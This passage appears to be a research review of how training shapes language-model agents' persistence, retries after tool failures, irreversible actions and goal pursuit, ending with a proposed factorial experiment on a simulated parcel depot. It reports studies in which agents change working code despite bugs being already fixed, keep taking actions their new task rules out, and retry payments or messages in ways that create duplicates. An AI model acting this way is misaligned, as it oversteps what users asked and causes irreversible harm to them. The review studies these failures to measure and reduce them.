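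By contrast, *AgentRobustBench* (2026) found that an agent trained with randomised disturbances gave up much less often after temporary tool errors than one trained on clean tasks, but made slightly more wrong calls. The model trained on clean tasks had 808 failures after such errors. In 380 of them it made no further call, often suggesting that the user try again later, and in nearly all the rest it made the wrong call. After training with randomised disturbances, the corresponding counts were about 240 and 462. The wrong calls typically changed the arguments when the agent should have repeated the call unchanged.

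Chen and colleagues note that this training disturbed observations, actions and rewards but included no failed tool responses. An agent can therefore become less likely to give up after tool failures even if it encountered none in training, which weakens the view that it must practise on them. The result also shows that an agent's willingness to continue can change separately from its judgment.

The three kinds of episode in Bench2Robust could show what fault training changes, because the two explanations predict different behaviour relative to an otherwise identical arm with reliable tools.

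| What training reinforces | Retrying can work | Only another tool can work | Nothing can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence as such | More retries | More retries of the blocked tool | More continued attempts |
| Better choice of response | More retries | Faster switches | Earlier honest reports |

Much fault training creates the situation in the first column, which cannot separate the explanations. The last column separates them most clearly, if training gave both arms some reason to stop.

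## What do irreversible steps teach an agent?

Training should reward checking before acting when an agent can't undo its mistakes, but may reward trying first and repairing the damage afterwards when it can. Simple arithmetic supports this, but there is little evidence from trained agents. No published experiment appears to have trained language-model agents on the same task with and without the ability to undo mistakes while holding everything else fixed.

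### Degrees of reversibility

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes by their effect on the outside world.

| Class | Way back | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | None needed, because the action changes nothing | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | An exact inverse | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable | A repair that leaves an acceptable state, at some cost | Sending an email and then a correction, cancelling a booking for a fee |
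| Irreversible | None, or only at a prohibitive cost | Settling a payment, deleting the only copy of some data |

"Idempotent" usually has a broader meaning, covering any action that has the same effect whether done once or twice. Deleting the only copy of a file is idempotent in that sense, since a second deletion does no further harm, but the agent still can't get the file back. A study of retrying therefore has to record both whether an action is safe to repeat and whether the agent can undo it.

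Zhai and colleagues also define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its available tools that fall in the first two classes. The ratio doesn't depend on how often the agent uses each tool, so a task with one irreversible tool out of four has a ratio of 0.75 whether the agent uses that tool on every turn or never. An experimenter would do better to design tasks that the agent can finish only by taking an irreversible step.

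The paper separates the state of the world from the agent's record of events. Software can always delete text from an agent's history, but that doesn't unsend an email. An undo command in an experiment should change only the state of the world. If it also erases the failed attempt from the history, it shortens the context and removes the agent's evidence about what went wrong.

### Permanent mistakes and ended episodes

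In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, an agent that pushes a box into the wrong corner can keep moving but can never win. In FrozenLake, falling into a hole normally ends the episode. The agent can't undo either mistake, but only the Sokoban agent can then choose whether to continue. Ending every episode at the first irreversible error removes the turns in which an agent could show over-persistence, and also shortens the episodes.

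Training software also normally resets the environment between episodes, so a mistake the agent can't undo lasts only until the next attempt. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) studied what happens without resets, using simulated robots rather than language models. It paired each irreversible task with a version that had the same layout but allowed recovery. In one pair, a robot arm moved an object near the edge of a table. If the object fell, it was out of reach in the irreversible version, but a shelf caught it in the recoverable one.

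As the target moved closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% for robots that learned without resets. It stayed at zero for robots with resets and for robots with the shelf.

This is the cleanest published manipulation of irreversibility, but it measures whether agents get trapped, not whether they become careful. The shelf result is nearly true by definition, because a fallen object is never out of reach there. The object left the table equally often in both versions, so nothing suggests that permanent falls taught the robots more care. In a separate navigation task, one system that planned with a learned model of its environment learned to avoid a permanent trap. It often got stuck while exploring, but eventually found a route fast enough to cross safely.

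For language-model agents, the irreversible steps in training will mostly be simulated. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, advises developers to train web agents only on sandboxed copies of a site, because an exploring agent might press a real "delete" button thousands of times. A simulated mistake can still teach an agent to be careful, but only if the damage lowers its final score. For example, if a simulated shop ignores duplicate orders, the agent loses nothing by ordering twice.

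### Check first or try first?

Suppose an agent has three actions. An unchecked try succeeds with probability 0.6. A check uses one action and raises the next try's chance of success to 0.8. If the software automatically undoes a failed try, the agent can make three tries, or check once and then try twice:

$$1 - 0.4^3 = 0.936, \qquad 1 - (0.2)(0.4) = 0.92$$

If an agent can't undo a failed try, its first failure decides the outcome. Checking before trying raises its probability of success from 0.6 to 0.8. Another possible setup allows undo, but each undo uses up an action.

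| Strategy | Undo is free | Undo uses an action | No undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try at once | 93.6% | 84% | 60% |
| Check, then try | 92% | 80% | 80% |

An agent with the same goal can do better by checking first when steps are irreversible and by retrying when they can be undone. But checking first gains 20 points when there is no undo, while skipping the check gains only 1.6 points when undoing carries no penalty. An agent that already tends to check might therefore keep doing so in both training arms, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that irreversibility makes no difference.

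The experimenter can choose numbers that avoid this. Let $p$ be the chance that an unchecked try succeeds and $c$ the chance after a check. With three actions, the two arms reward opposite habits when

$$p < c < 1 - (1-p)^2$$

With $p = 0.6$, that means any $c$ between 0.6 and 0.84. At $c = 0.7$, skipping the check gains 5.6 points with free undo and loses 10 points without it, so the gain and loss are closer in size.

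The actions used for undoing matter more in longer episodes. If an agent has five actions and each undo uses one, it can make three unchecked tries and succeed 93.6% of the time, or two checked tries and succeed 96% of the time. Checking can therefore improve results even when every step is reversible.

An agent trained without undo also gets no practice at successful retries. If it later gives up early when tools fail temporarily, it may be inexperienced rather than cautious. The test should include both irreversible steps and ordinary tool errors, to see whether the agent is careful only when a mistake can't be undone.

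### The same task with and without undo

The cleanest experiment would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks and give only one copy a working undo command. Reasoning length, the number of turns and the untrained model's success rate should match across the two conditions.

Success rates are the hardest to match. In the example above, a model that never checks starts at 93.6% with free undo and 60% without it. The experimenter could bring both arms to 60% by making each try in the undo arm succeed only 26% of the time, but agents in that arm would fail many more tries. Running the undo arm at both levels of difficulty would show whether the result depends on the difficulty chosen.

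Episodes without undo will also tend to be shorter, since an agent has little left to do after a permanent failure. Giving each episode several independent jobs would help, because an agent that spoiled one could still work on the others.

A second pair of experimental arms with unrestricted reasoning would measure the total effect, since an agent may take care by thinking longer before an irreversible step instead of making a separate check.

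An undo command also gives the agent another action to choose from and adds text to its prompt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) prompts agents that have a rollback tool to use it when recent actions repeat without progress or rest on an assumption that now looks wrong. Agents without the tool don't see this advice. If agents with the tool abandon failing approaches sooner, the advice might be the cause, even if they never use the tool.

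Even the order of the options can affect what a model chooses. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) asked models what to do after a timeout and varied the order of four possible actions. Two models chose to retry 17–27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first. Adding a fifth option could plausibly shift their choices too.

The control is a dummy command. Both arms would have a command with the same name, position, resource use and description, such as "Shows the state before your last action and restores it where the system allows". In one arm the command restores the earlier state, and in the other it only displays that state. The description is true in both arms, so the agent without undo doesn't have to learn that its instructions are false. A third arm with no such command would show how much the extra option and text matter by themselves.

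### Agents that can go back

An agent that can undo its actions may not use that ability well. In *Travel Back To Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let agents return four simulated environments to earlier states, within a limit of 60 model calls. The ability to rewind lowered the success rate of an untrained model with a simple prompt by 0.4 to 0.8 points in all four environments. They also trained an agent to rewind and to write a short lesson from each abandoned attempt. On Minesweeper, this agent succeeded 58.8% of the time with rewinding switched off, 63.5% with it on, and 95.3% when it had up to three attempts guided by its lessons.

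This comparison changes what a trained agent may do at test time, but it does not test what training with undo teaches. An agent that learned to rely on rewinding may also do worse without it. Rewinding replaces the abandoned attempt in the agent's history with the lesson, so it changes the agent's context as well as the world.

Some systems undo moves for the agent. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) describes an algorithm that takes back a move when its value looks much lower than expected. This reduced falls by more than 99.8% in CliffWalking, a simple grid game, but it provides little evidence about retrying because the agent never chooses to go back.

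The closest evidence that an agent can learn to be careful comes from *PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to decide how many moves to make before looking at the result. In one Sokoban puzzle, a policy that always made four moves at a time pushed a box into a corner. The trained model made the risky push as a single move, then looked at the board before continuing. It wrote no chain of thought, so a model can learn when to look without producing more reasoning tokens.

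But the benefit was smaller where mistakes were permanent. Compared with the best fixed number of moves, the trained model's success rate was 3.1 points higher on Sokoban and 15.6 points higher on a sliding puzzle in which every move is reversible. The sliding puzzle also allowed 15 looks per episode and Sokoban only six, so these results don't show whether irreversibility increased or reduced the benefit.

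### What RAGEN's environments can show

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in three simple games and a simulated online shop. These environments seem to offer a ready-made comparison.

| Game | Randomness | Permanent mistakes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | One of two options pays out at random | None to recover from, since there is only one turn | Always 0.15 for the safe option, 1 with a 25% chance for the risky one |
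| Sokoban | None | The agent can push boxes but can't pull them back | 10 for finishing, plus or minus 1 for each box on or off target, minus 0.1 per action |
| FrozenLake | Each move goes the intended way a third of the time and sideways otherwise | Holes | 1 for reaching the goal, otherwise 0 |

Sokoban and FrozenLake both allow permanent mistakes, so comparing them doesn't show how irreversible tasks differ from reversible ones. The two tasks also differ in randomness and rewards. On FrozenLake, training was more stable with GRPO than with PPO, a common alternative, but on Sokoban it was less stable. The comparison gives no evidence that irreversibility caused this difference. The researchers suggest that FrozenLake's randomness makes it hard for PPO to estimate how good a position is.

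The results count against the simple prediction that irreversible tasks make agents reason at length. On Sokoban, the model's reasoning shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. A version trained without written reasoning succeeded almost as often (20.7% versus 21.5%). Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward did not distinguish sound reasoning from lucky trial and error. A larger model, or a training setup that rewarded careful planning, might produce a different result.

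Models allowed one action per turn solved 12.1% of Sokoban puzzles, while those allowed up to six solved 33.6%. An episode lasted at most five turns, so the models limited to one action per turn had only five moves. The difference therefore isn't good evidence that acting without checking helps when mistakes are permanent.

Researchers could make these games a proper test by changing one rule at a time. In FrozenLake, for example, a fall could return the agent to its last safe square in one arm and leave it stuck in the hole until the step cap in the other. The ice could be equally slippery in both arms, whereas moves always had their intended effect in the version Zhu and colleagues used to compare models in matched states.

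### When a retry does the job twice

A retry can itself be the irreversible step. If a payment went through but its confirmation got lost, retrying charges the customer twice.

One safeguard is an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. Liu and colleagues count a retry as justified if it reuses a valid key, or if the agent has proof that the first request had no effect and can't take effect later. Their test gives the agent one decision after a timeout and scores it in three cases, where the first request has failed, is still running, or has succeeded but isn't visible yet. Retrying without a valid key gives the right result in the first case and a duplicate in the other two.

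GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused the valid key in every case. GPT-5.6 Luna did so less reliably when the prompt also mentioned an invalid key, and its reliability depended heavily on how the prompt described that invalid key.

| Description of the invalid key | Justified retry | Unjustified retry | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
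| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |

In the last row, Luna retried in 21 of 40 cases, but about half of those retries risked a duplicate. A plain retry rate would count them all as persistence. An experimenter also can't judge a retry only by its result, because an unjustified retry sometimes turns out well by luck.

Checking whether an action worked before retrying it helps a great deal, at least when software does the checking. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) compared an agent instructed to retry immediately with one whose software checked first. One task included sending a customer exactly one welcome message. When faults were frequent in this task, checking reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% and raised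 the success rate from 64% to 100%.

A separate run with fewer faults also included checking without ever retrying. This succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for checking and then retrying and 58% for retrying at once. The first two figures may differ only by chance, but most of the benefit seems to have come from the check.

Idempotency keys help only if the server supports them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a lost confirmation. Automatic retries caused duplicates in 53.3% of trials. Adding keys lowered this only to 45.4%, because three of the twelve tasks used a service that recognised them. When the fault came before the action took effect, retrying caused no duplicates in the runs where the agent could do the task normally.

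These studies test decisions, or the software around a fixed model, and don't train agents. But they suggest a training experiment that needs no undo command. In one arm, every timeout would come before the action took effect, so a retry would always be safe. In the other, half the timeouts would come after the action took effect, and a retry would then create a duplicate that the agent couldn't cancel. Both arms would have the same error message, tools and number of timeouts, and a reliable way to check whether the action had worked.

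With a small penalty per call, an agent in the first arm should learn to retry immediately after a timeout, while one in the second should learn to check first whether anything is left to do. Both could finish equally many tasks after equally many timeouts, but the second would retry immediately much less often. Counting only immediate retries would make the second agent's checking look like a lack of persistence.

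## Does persistence show that an agent pursues a goal?

Persistence is weak evidence that an agent pursues a goal, because an agent can keep acting after an obstacle for reasons unrelated to what its actions achieve. Suppose an agent has to export a sales report. The export tool fails ten times, and the agent calls it an eleventh time. To conclude that the agent is pursuing the goal of exporting the report, we need four premises:

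1. An obstacle stopped the agent's action.
2. The agent kept acting afterwards.
3. Its later actions could still achieve the goal.
4. It chose them because they could achieve the goal.

A log of the calls can establish the first two, and an experimenter who controls the tool knows whether the third is true. The fourth is harder to establish because it concerns what the agent would have done in other circumstances. If the agent would have made the eleventh call even after the user cancelled the report, the goal doesn't explain the call.

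At least four explanations other than goal pursuit fit a log in which an agent persists. The agent may have a habit of answering a failed call with another call. It may be in a loop, copying its own recent output. It may have become more competent, so it continues where a weaker agent would have run out of ideas. Or its instructions or software may force it to continue. Goal pursuit, as used here, requires an agent to change its methods when something blocks them and its direction when the goal changes.

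### Tests from animal psychology

Psychologists face the same problem with a rat that keeps pressing a lever. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* defines goal-directed action as action based on both knowing what it causes and valuing that outcome. An experimenter can change either the knowledge or the value and see whether the action changes too.

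*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the two standard tests. In contingency degradation, the animal starts to receive the reward whether or not it presses the lever. In devaluation, the lever still works but the reward loses its value. *Investigating habits* recounts an early devaluation experiment by Adams, who paired the reward with a drug that causes nausea and then returned the animals to the task without the reward. Animals with limited training pressed less. Withholding the reward mattered because the animals could otherwise have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant.

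A language-model agent can read the results of its actions, so the equivalent precaution is to measure its first action after the change, before the environment responds.

Long training doesn't guarantee a habit, though. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments in which repetition did not make people's behaviour more habitual. Researchers therefore can't assume that an agent acts out of habit just because it had many training episodes.

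### The old action under a new task

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested what agents do when the goal changes. Partway through recorded episodes, they kept the history and current observation but replaced the task with one that ruled out the next recorded action. For example, if the agent had chosen blue on a product page, the new task might ask for red. They replayed each case to confirm that the agent could still complete the new task.

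They then trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, with GRPO in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (a text simulation of science experiments) and WebShop (a simulated shop). The first three rows of the table show how often the agent chose the old action under the new task. The last two show its success on kinds of task it had not trained on.

| | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
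| Old action, before training | 1.4% | 0.5% | 10.0% |
| Old action, after ordinary training | 12.5% | 2.6% | 34.8% |
| Old action, after training with task contrasts | 8.6% | 1.1% | 28.4% |
| Success after ordinary training | 46.7% | 22.3% | 70.4% |
| Success after training with task contrasts | 59.4% | 26.7% | 74.5% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the agent more likely to carry on with an action that its task ruled out. This is persistence without goal pursuit, since choosing blue does nothing for a user who wants red. (Nothing fails in this test, so it measures persistence with an action rather than persistence after an obstacle.)

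Training might do this because the agent's earlier actions usually reveal the task by the middle of an episode. If the agent has picked up a phone and walked to a safe, putting the phone in the safe is a good guess whether or not it reads the instruction. Training reinforces the right action either way. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that the trained model attended less to the task description and more to the current observation.

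An agent can repeat old actions more often without becoming less sensitive to its task. To measure sensitivity, we also need to know how often it takes the same action when the task calls for it. Suppose training raises the rate of choosing blue from 10% to 35% when the user wants red (the new task), and from 30% to 90% when the user wants blue. The agent makes more mistakes on the new task, but the gap between the two rates has grown from 20 to 55 percentage points. The scoring could also exaggerate the increase in old actions, because a response with no readable action counts as not repeating the old one. An agent that only learned the right format would then appear more persistent.

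Other results make the habit explanation more plausible. In 20 of 21 combinations of model and environment, the seven models trained by imitation chose the old action more often after training. The over-persistence that Dang and colleagues saw after longer supervision therefore need not reflect a stronger goal. One model correctly stated that it had to put two phones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. That an agent can state its goal is thus poor evidence that the goal controls its actions.

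Agents also act when they have no task. When Liu and colleagues replaced the task with "xxxx" and allowed the agent to ask a question instead of acting, GPT-5.6 Sol still acted in 81.3% of responses in ALFWorld. It acted in 99.7% of responses when the next step was obvious from the history, and in 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a procedure. Some of these actions may be based on sensible guesses about the task, so this test is less informative than giving the agent a new task.

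The remedy was to train on task contrasts. In the version for imitation learning, the software measures how improbable the model finds a recorded response under the original task and under a similar but different one. If $L$ is the average negative log-probability per token, the ratio of interest is

$$\rho = \frac{L_{\text{different task}}}{L_{\text{original task}}}$$

and the software penalises the model when $\rho$ falls below its value at the start of training. For example, if the two quantities start at 1.5 and 1.0 and fall to 0.22 and 0.20, the ratio drops from 1.5 to 1.1. The model has learned to predict the response almost equally well under either task, so it incurs a penalty. Using random tasks instead of similar ones brought little benefit, probably because the response was already unlikely under an unrelated task.

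The reinforcement learning version instead takes about 30% of the responses with negative advantages, pairs them with a similar task, and makes them less likely there as well. This removed between 26% and 69% of the increase in old actions. However, it discourages a bad response under both tasks, and Liu and colleagues did not compare it with extra updates under the original task alone, so the contrast between tasks may not explain the whole improvement.

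### Decisive or stubborn?

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make agents repeat themselves. In the locked-chest puzzles of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, where the key fails a fifth of the time even if the lock hasn't changed, it is possible to calculate the best response to each failure. If the lock has changed with probability $\pi$ and the player has one try left, the key works with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$ and the other tool with probability $\pi$. Switching is better when

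$$\pi > \frac{0.8}{1.8} \approx 0.44$$

If locks change 5% of the time, the chance that this one has changed is 21% after one failure and 57% after two, so the best player retries once and then switches. If locks change 30% of the time, the chance is already 68% after one failure, so the best player switches immediately. Reinforcement learning moved the models towards these choices in all three cases and closed 74–95% of the gap in reward between the untrained models and the best possible player. The models had become more decisive, but a researcher who looked only at first failures where locks rarely change would see more retrying and might call them stubborn.

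The models changed methods when something blocked them, but the goal of every puzzle was to leave the room, so a learned rule such as "after two failures, try the other tool" would produce the same choices. In one run, the behavior did generalize. The model became 93 percentage points more likely to switch on a type of obstacle where it had never tried the other tool during training. To find out whether leaving was the model's goal, a test would have to give it some reason to stay.

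The models initially failed to learn switches that they rarely tried, but 15 of 20 runs learned one such switch when given four or eight times as much training. How the software grouped the attempts also mattered. With the same total number of attempts, nine of ten runs learned to switch in groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten did so in groups of 256. Stubbornness after training may therefore mean that the agent seldom found the workaround, so experimenters should measure how often the untrained model finds it and use the same group size in every arm.

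### Loops, competence and instructions

An agent stuck in a loop can look as if it is pursuing a goal. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes a computer-using agent that was asked to find a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, although YouTube began in 2005. The agent sorted the videos by date and kept scrolling. An experimenter could test for a loop by replacing the record of earlier scrolls with a short summary of the same facts. If the agent then stops, its own repeated output probably kept it scrolling.

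To separate competence from motivation, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

The models built towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only imprecisely. The researchers estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of the task separately. Suppose that random choices give a tower of 15 cm. A model that could build 18 cm but builds 17 gains 2 of a possible 3 cm, so it scores 0.67. A weaker model that can build only 16 cm and does so scores 1. In the actual experiment, every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole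 task. The method assumes that models perform to their full ability on the small tasks. If a model underperforms there too, the method will underestimate its abilities and overstate its goal-directedness.

Everitt and colleagues also knocked down a model's tower partway through and recorded whether the model rebuilt it. Except for the Gemini models, models ranked the same on this test as on the main measure. But a model could still rebuild out of routine rather than to reach a goal. The researchers also counted repeated measurements as a sign of effort, but weaker models sometimes got stuck in loops that looked like diligence.

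The same approach can adjust for differences in skill in a persistence experiment. Researchers first measure how often each agent recovers from a failure when it can't stop, then repeat the test with stopping allowed. Suppose a trained agent recovers in 60% of cases when it can't stop and 48% when it can, while an untrained agent recovers in 40% and 32%. Both agents keep 80% of their original recovery rate when stopping is allowed, so the trained agent's advantage reflects skill. The researchers should still count how often each agent quits, because quitting only in hopeless cases doesn't lower an agent's recovery rate.

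Instructions can have a larger effect than extra reasoning. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents changed the working code anyway in 35–65% of cases. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found the same behavior in 60–90% of runs with four other models. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone.

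| Instruction | Left the code alone |
|---|---|
| The bug report only | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 88.5% |

The wording changed the rate by 52 percentage points, while raising the model's reasoning effort from low to the maximum changed it by about four. But the last instruction did not improve the agent's judgment. When Gloaguen and colleagues supplied code with an inadequate fix, the same instruction raised the share of cases in which the agent wrongly did nothing from 77.3% to 93.6%.

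Software also affects persistence. On the impossible tasks of Cheng and colleagues, splitting the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average rate of wrongly continuing from 54.6% to 17.5%. Instructions are a slightly different case, because an instruction to edit the code may change the goal itself. Experimenters should therefore keep the stated goal the same and vary only the instructions about stopping.

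### Evidence from inside the model

An agent can also pursue a goal and fail because it has misunderstood its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in MiniGrid, where the model GPT-OSS-20B had to walk to a goal square on a grid it could see in full. The agent did about equally well when the start and the goal were swapped, so its direction followed the goal. But it also tended to move towards keys, which are useful in many games. In grids with a useless key and no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key.

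Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the agent's picture of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. An agent that keeps walking into a wall might therefore be pursuing its goal through a door it wrongly represents as being there. Some of these matches would occur by chance, since any inaccurate map makes some wrong moves look right. Evidence that the reconstructed map causes the behaviour is also weak, because altering the model's internal activity changed its moves only when the researchers intervened on every layer at once.

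Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for goals inside models that write code. They count something as a goal only if it exists before the action begins, allows different means, and lasts while the model carries it out. They found such a goal encoded in 122 attention heads, the components a model uses to gather information from earlier text. When they copied this encoding from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually carried out the same operation in C++.

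The encoding persisted while the model worked undisturbed, but the model handled obstacles badly. The researchers forced it to begin a line of code with a misleading fragment and checked whether it still completed the right operation. For example, the task might be to count the words that start with a vowel, while the forced fragment counts all the words. The model could recover by subtracting the words that don't start with a vowel.

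| Forced beginning | Still completed the right operation |
|---|---|
| Helpful | 97% |
| Easy to work around | 63% |
| Hard to work around | 15% |

A model can maintain a goal internally and still fail to persist past an obstacle. Liu and colleagues' agents, however, kept taking actions that no longer served their goal. Lack of skill may explain much of the model's failure to persist, because the hard cases require some ingenuity and the model had no chance to reason first.

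Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that the model repeatedly rereads its goal from the task description rather than carrying it forward. When they replaced the internal activity for the task description with activity from a different task, the model switched to the other task's next operation in 89% of cases. Replacing the activity for the code written so far did this in only 6%. That code fitted both tasks equally well, whereas the history in the household and shopping tests favoured the old action. This difference may explain why the result seems to conflict with the finding that agents ignore a new task. A goal-change test should therefore include histories that favour the old action, since other histories may make an agent look more responsive than it is.

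### Five checks for a persistence experiment

An experimenter can test the fourth premise by changing the goal, making it worthless, blocking one route to it, or making it impossible to reach, and by comparing agents of equal skill. The explanations predict different results in these tests.

| Explanation | New goal | Worthless goal | Blocked route | Impossible task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of the assigned goal | Works towards the new goal | Drops that job only | Finds another route | Stops once the evidence is clear |
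| Habit or loop | Repeats the old action | Continues | Repeats the blocked action | Continues |
| Greater competence alone | Succeeds more often | Continues no more than before | Finds another route more often | Continues no more than before |

Only the first four columns show behaviour from single agents. The comparison at equal skill tests the last row, because an advantage due to competence alone should disappear when skill is equal. Removing the repeated calls from the history separates loops from habits. Instructions or software could produce almost any of these patterns, so the experimenter has to repeat the tests with neutral wording and a working option to stop.

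The goal should change after the same number of turns in every arm. In tests that switched agents between goals, *Technical Report* (2025) found that their stated goals drifted further from the original the longer they had spent on another goal.

To make a goal worthless, the experimenter should give the agent a fact and let it draw the conclusion. Telling it "the customer has cancelled the order" tests whether it cares about the outcome, whereas "stop working on the order" tests obedience. The agent should also have a second job that keeps its value. If it gives up sooner on both jobs, the news has probably just made it less active. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* used a similar control, in which mice were fed beforehand with either the flavour they had worked for or a different one, so that a general loss of appetite could not explain the result.

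An agent can't be blamed for continuing an impossible task before it could have known the task was impossible. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) defines $t^\star$ as the first point at which decisive evidence about feasibility is available. If that point comes at turn six and the agent stops at turn eight, it continued for only two turns too many. When tools fail at random, there may be no single decisive moment, so the experimenter would have to choose a threshold, such as a 95% probability that the tool is broken.

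An agent that fails the goal-change test may still be pursuing the old goal, which would be more worrying than a habit. An experimenter can find out by changing the goal and blocking the old action at the same time. Suppose a user asks the agent to email a report to a client, then says the client must not receive it, and the email tool stops working. An agent acting from habit will probably call the email tool again, whereas one that still pursues the old goal may put the report in a folder the client can open.

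## What experiment would separate all the factors?

No published experiment appears to have trained language-model agents while independently varying reasoning tokens, turns, random outcomes, tool failures and irreversible steps. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) varied only tool failures. It trained a three-billion-parameter model with tool calls failing at random, at rates from 0% to 10%, and kept the reward and all other settings constant. Success on a test without failures barely changed, but such a test can't show how an agent responds to failures.

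Researchers have also crossed several factors without training the agents. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight combinations of four additions to a coding agent. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tested all eight combinations of three tools for translating mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The design proposed below crosses all five factors in training.

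### Why change several things at once?

The obvious plan is to train a baseline agent and then five more, each with one factor changed. This misses effects that appear only in combination. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, gives an example from the Swedish manufacturer SKF, which tested changes to its roller bearings. One change was to the heat treatment of the inner ring, and another was to how closely the outer ring fits the balls. Averaged over a third change that made little difference, the bearings lasted this many hours:

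| | Standard fit | New fit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard heat treatment | 18 | 23 |
| New heat treatment | 21 | 106.5 |

SKF gained 88.5 hours by changing the heat treatment and the fit together. If it had tried one change at a time, it would have gained 3 hours from the heat treatment and 5 from the fit, and might have dropped both.

A factorial experiment crosses the factors and so measures both main effects and interactions. A main effect is the average result with a factor at its high level minus the average at its low level. For the heat treatment this is 63.75 − 20.5, or 43.25 hours. The interaction is half the difference between the effect of the heat treatment with the new fit and its effect with the standard fit:

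$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(106.5-23)-(21-18)\bigr] = 40.25$$

When an interaction is this large, the main effect can mislead. Bearings gained 3 hours from the heat treatment with one fit and 83.5 with the other, so the average gain of about 43 hours describes neither case. Agents might show the same pattern if long reasoning makes them persist only when they have error messages to reason about.

### A parcel depot with five switches

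The experiment needs tasks in which each factor can change alone. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) used TextWorld, which generates text adventure games and has separate settings for the number of rooms, the number of objects and quest length. But their longer quests also had more rooms and objects. On programming tasks, they raised the limit on tool calls from 10 to 40 and, at the same time, the token limit from 3,000 to 6,000. Success after training rose from 3% to 22%, and either increase could be the reason.

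Suppose instead that an agent runs a simulated parcel depot. Each episode is an order of three parcels. For each parcel, the agent tells a robot to fetch an item, prints a label and dispatches the parcel, so each episode takes nine calls.

| Factor | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 300 tokens per turn | 750 tokens per turn |
| Turns | About 16 | About 40, because each parcel also needs eight routine forms |
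| Random outcomes | The robot always brings the right item | For two of the three parcels, the robot brings a neighbouring item half the time |
| Tool failures | The printer always works | For two of the three parcels, half of print calls time out. In one episode in ten, the printer never works and the agent has to use a slower one |
| Irreversibility | The agent can recall a dispatched parcel | The agent can't recall it |

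Each kind of resistance affects a different tool, so the experimenter can switch one without changing the others. The robot always reports truthfully which item it brought.

The robot and the printer each add about two calls per episode at their high levels. At their low levels, they require a routine confirmation equally often, so resistance doesn't lengthen the episodes. The forms never fail, so long episodes contain no more obstacles than short ones. The first parcel's forms come after its label, so the first obstacle can occur early in both long and short episodes.

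Even in the short episodes, 75% contain at least one wrong item when random outcomes are switched on. The step caps of 40 and 64 turns leave about 24 spare turns at both levels. Tight caps would be a problem. On games that take four steps to solve, Wang and Ammanabrolu's trained agent succeeded 55% of the time with a cap of 6 steps and 88% with a cap of 16.

The levels of reasoning and turns also allow a direct comparison of thinking with acting, because 16 turns of 750 tokens and 40 turns of 300 tokens both total 12,000 tokens per episode.

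Irreversibility matters because one parcel in each order has an out-of-date address. Checking all three addresses takes three calls. An agent that skips the checks learns the right address when it dispatches the parcel, and can then recall and resend it in two calls. Skipping the checks therefore saves one call if recall works, but checking first is essential if it doesn't. As with the dummy undo command described earlier, the recall command exists at both levels but restores the parcel at only one.

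Every agent also needs a reason to stop. In all versions of the depot, one episode in five includes a parcel whose item is out of stock, and reporting this correctly counts as completing the parcel. The reward is

$$R = S\,(1 - 0.005\,n)$$

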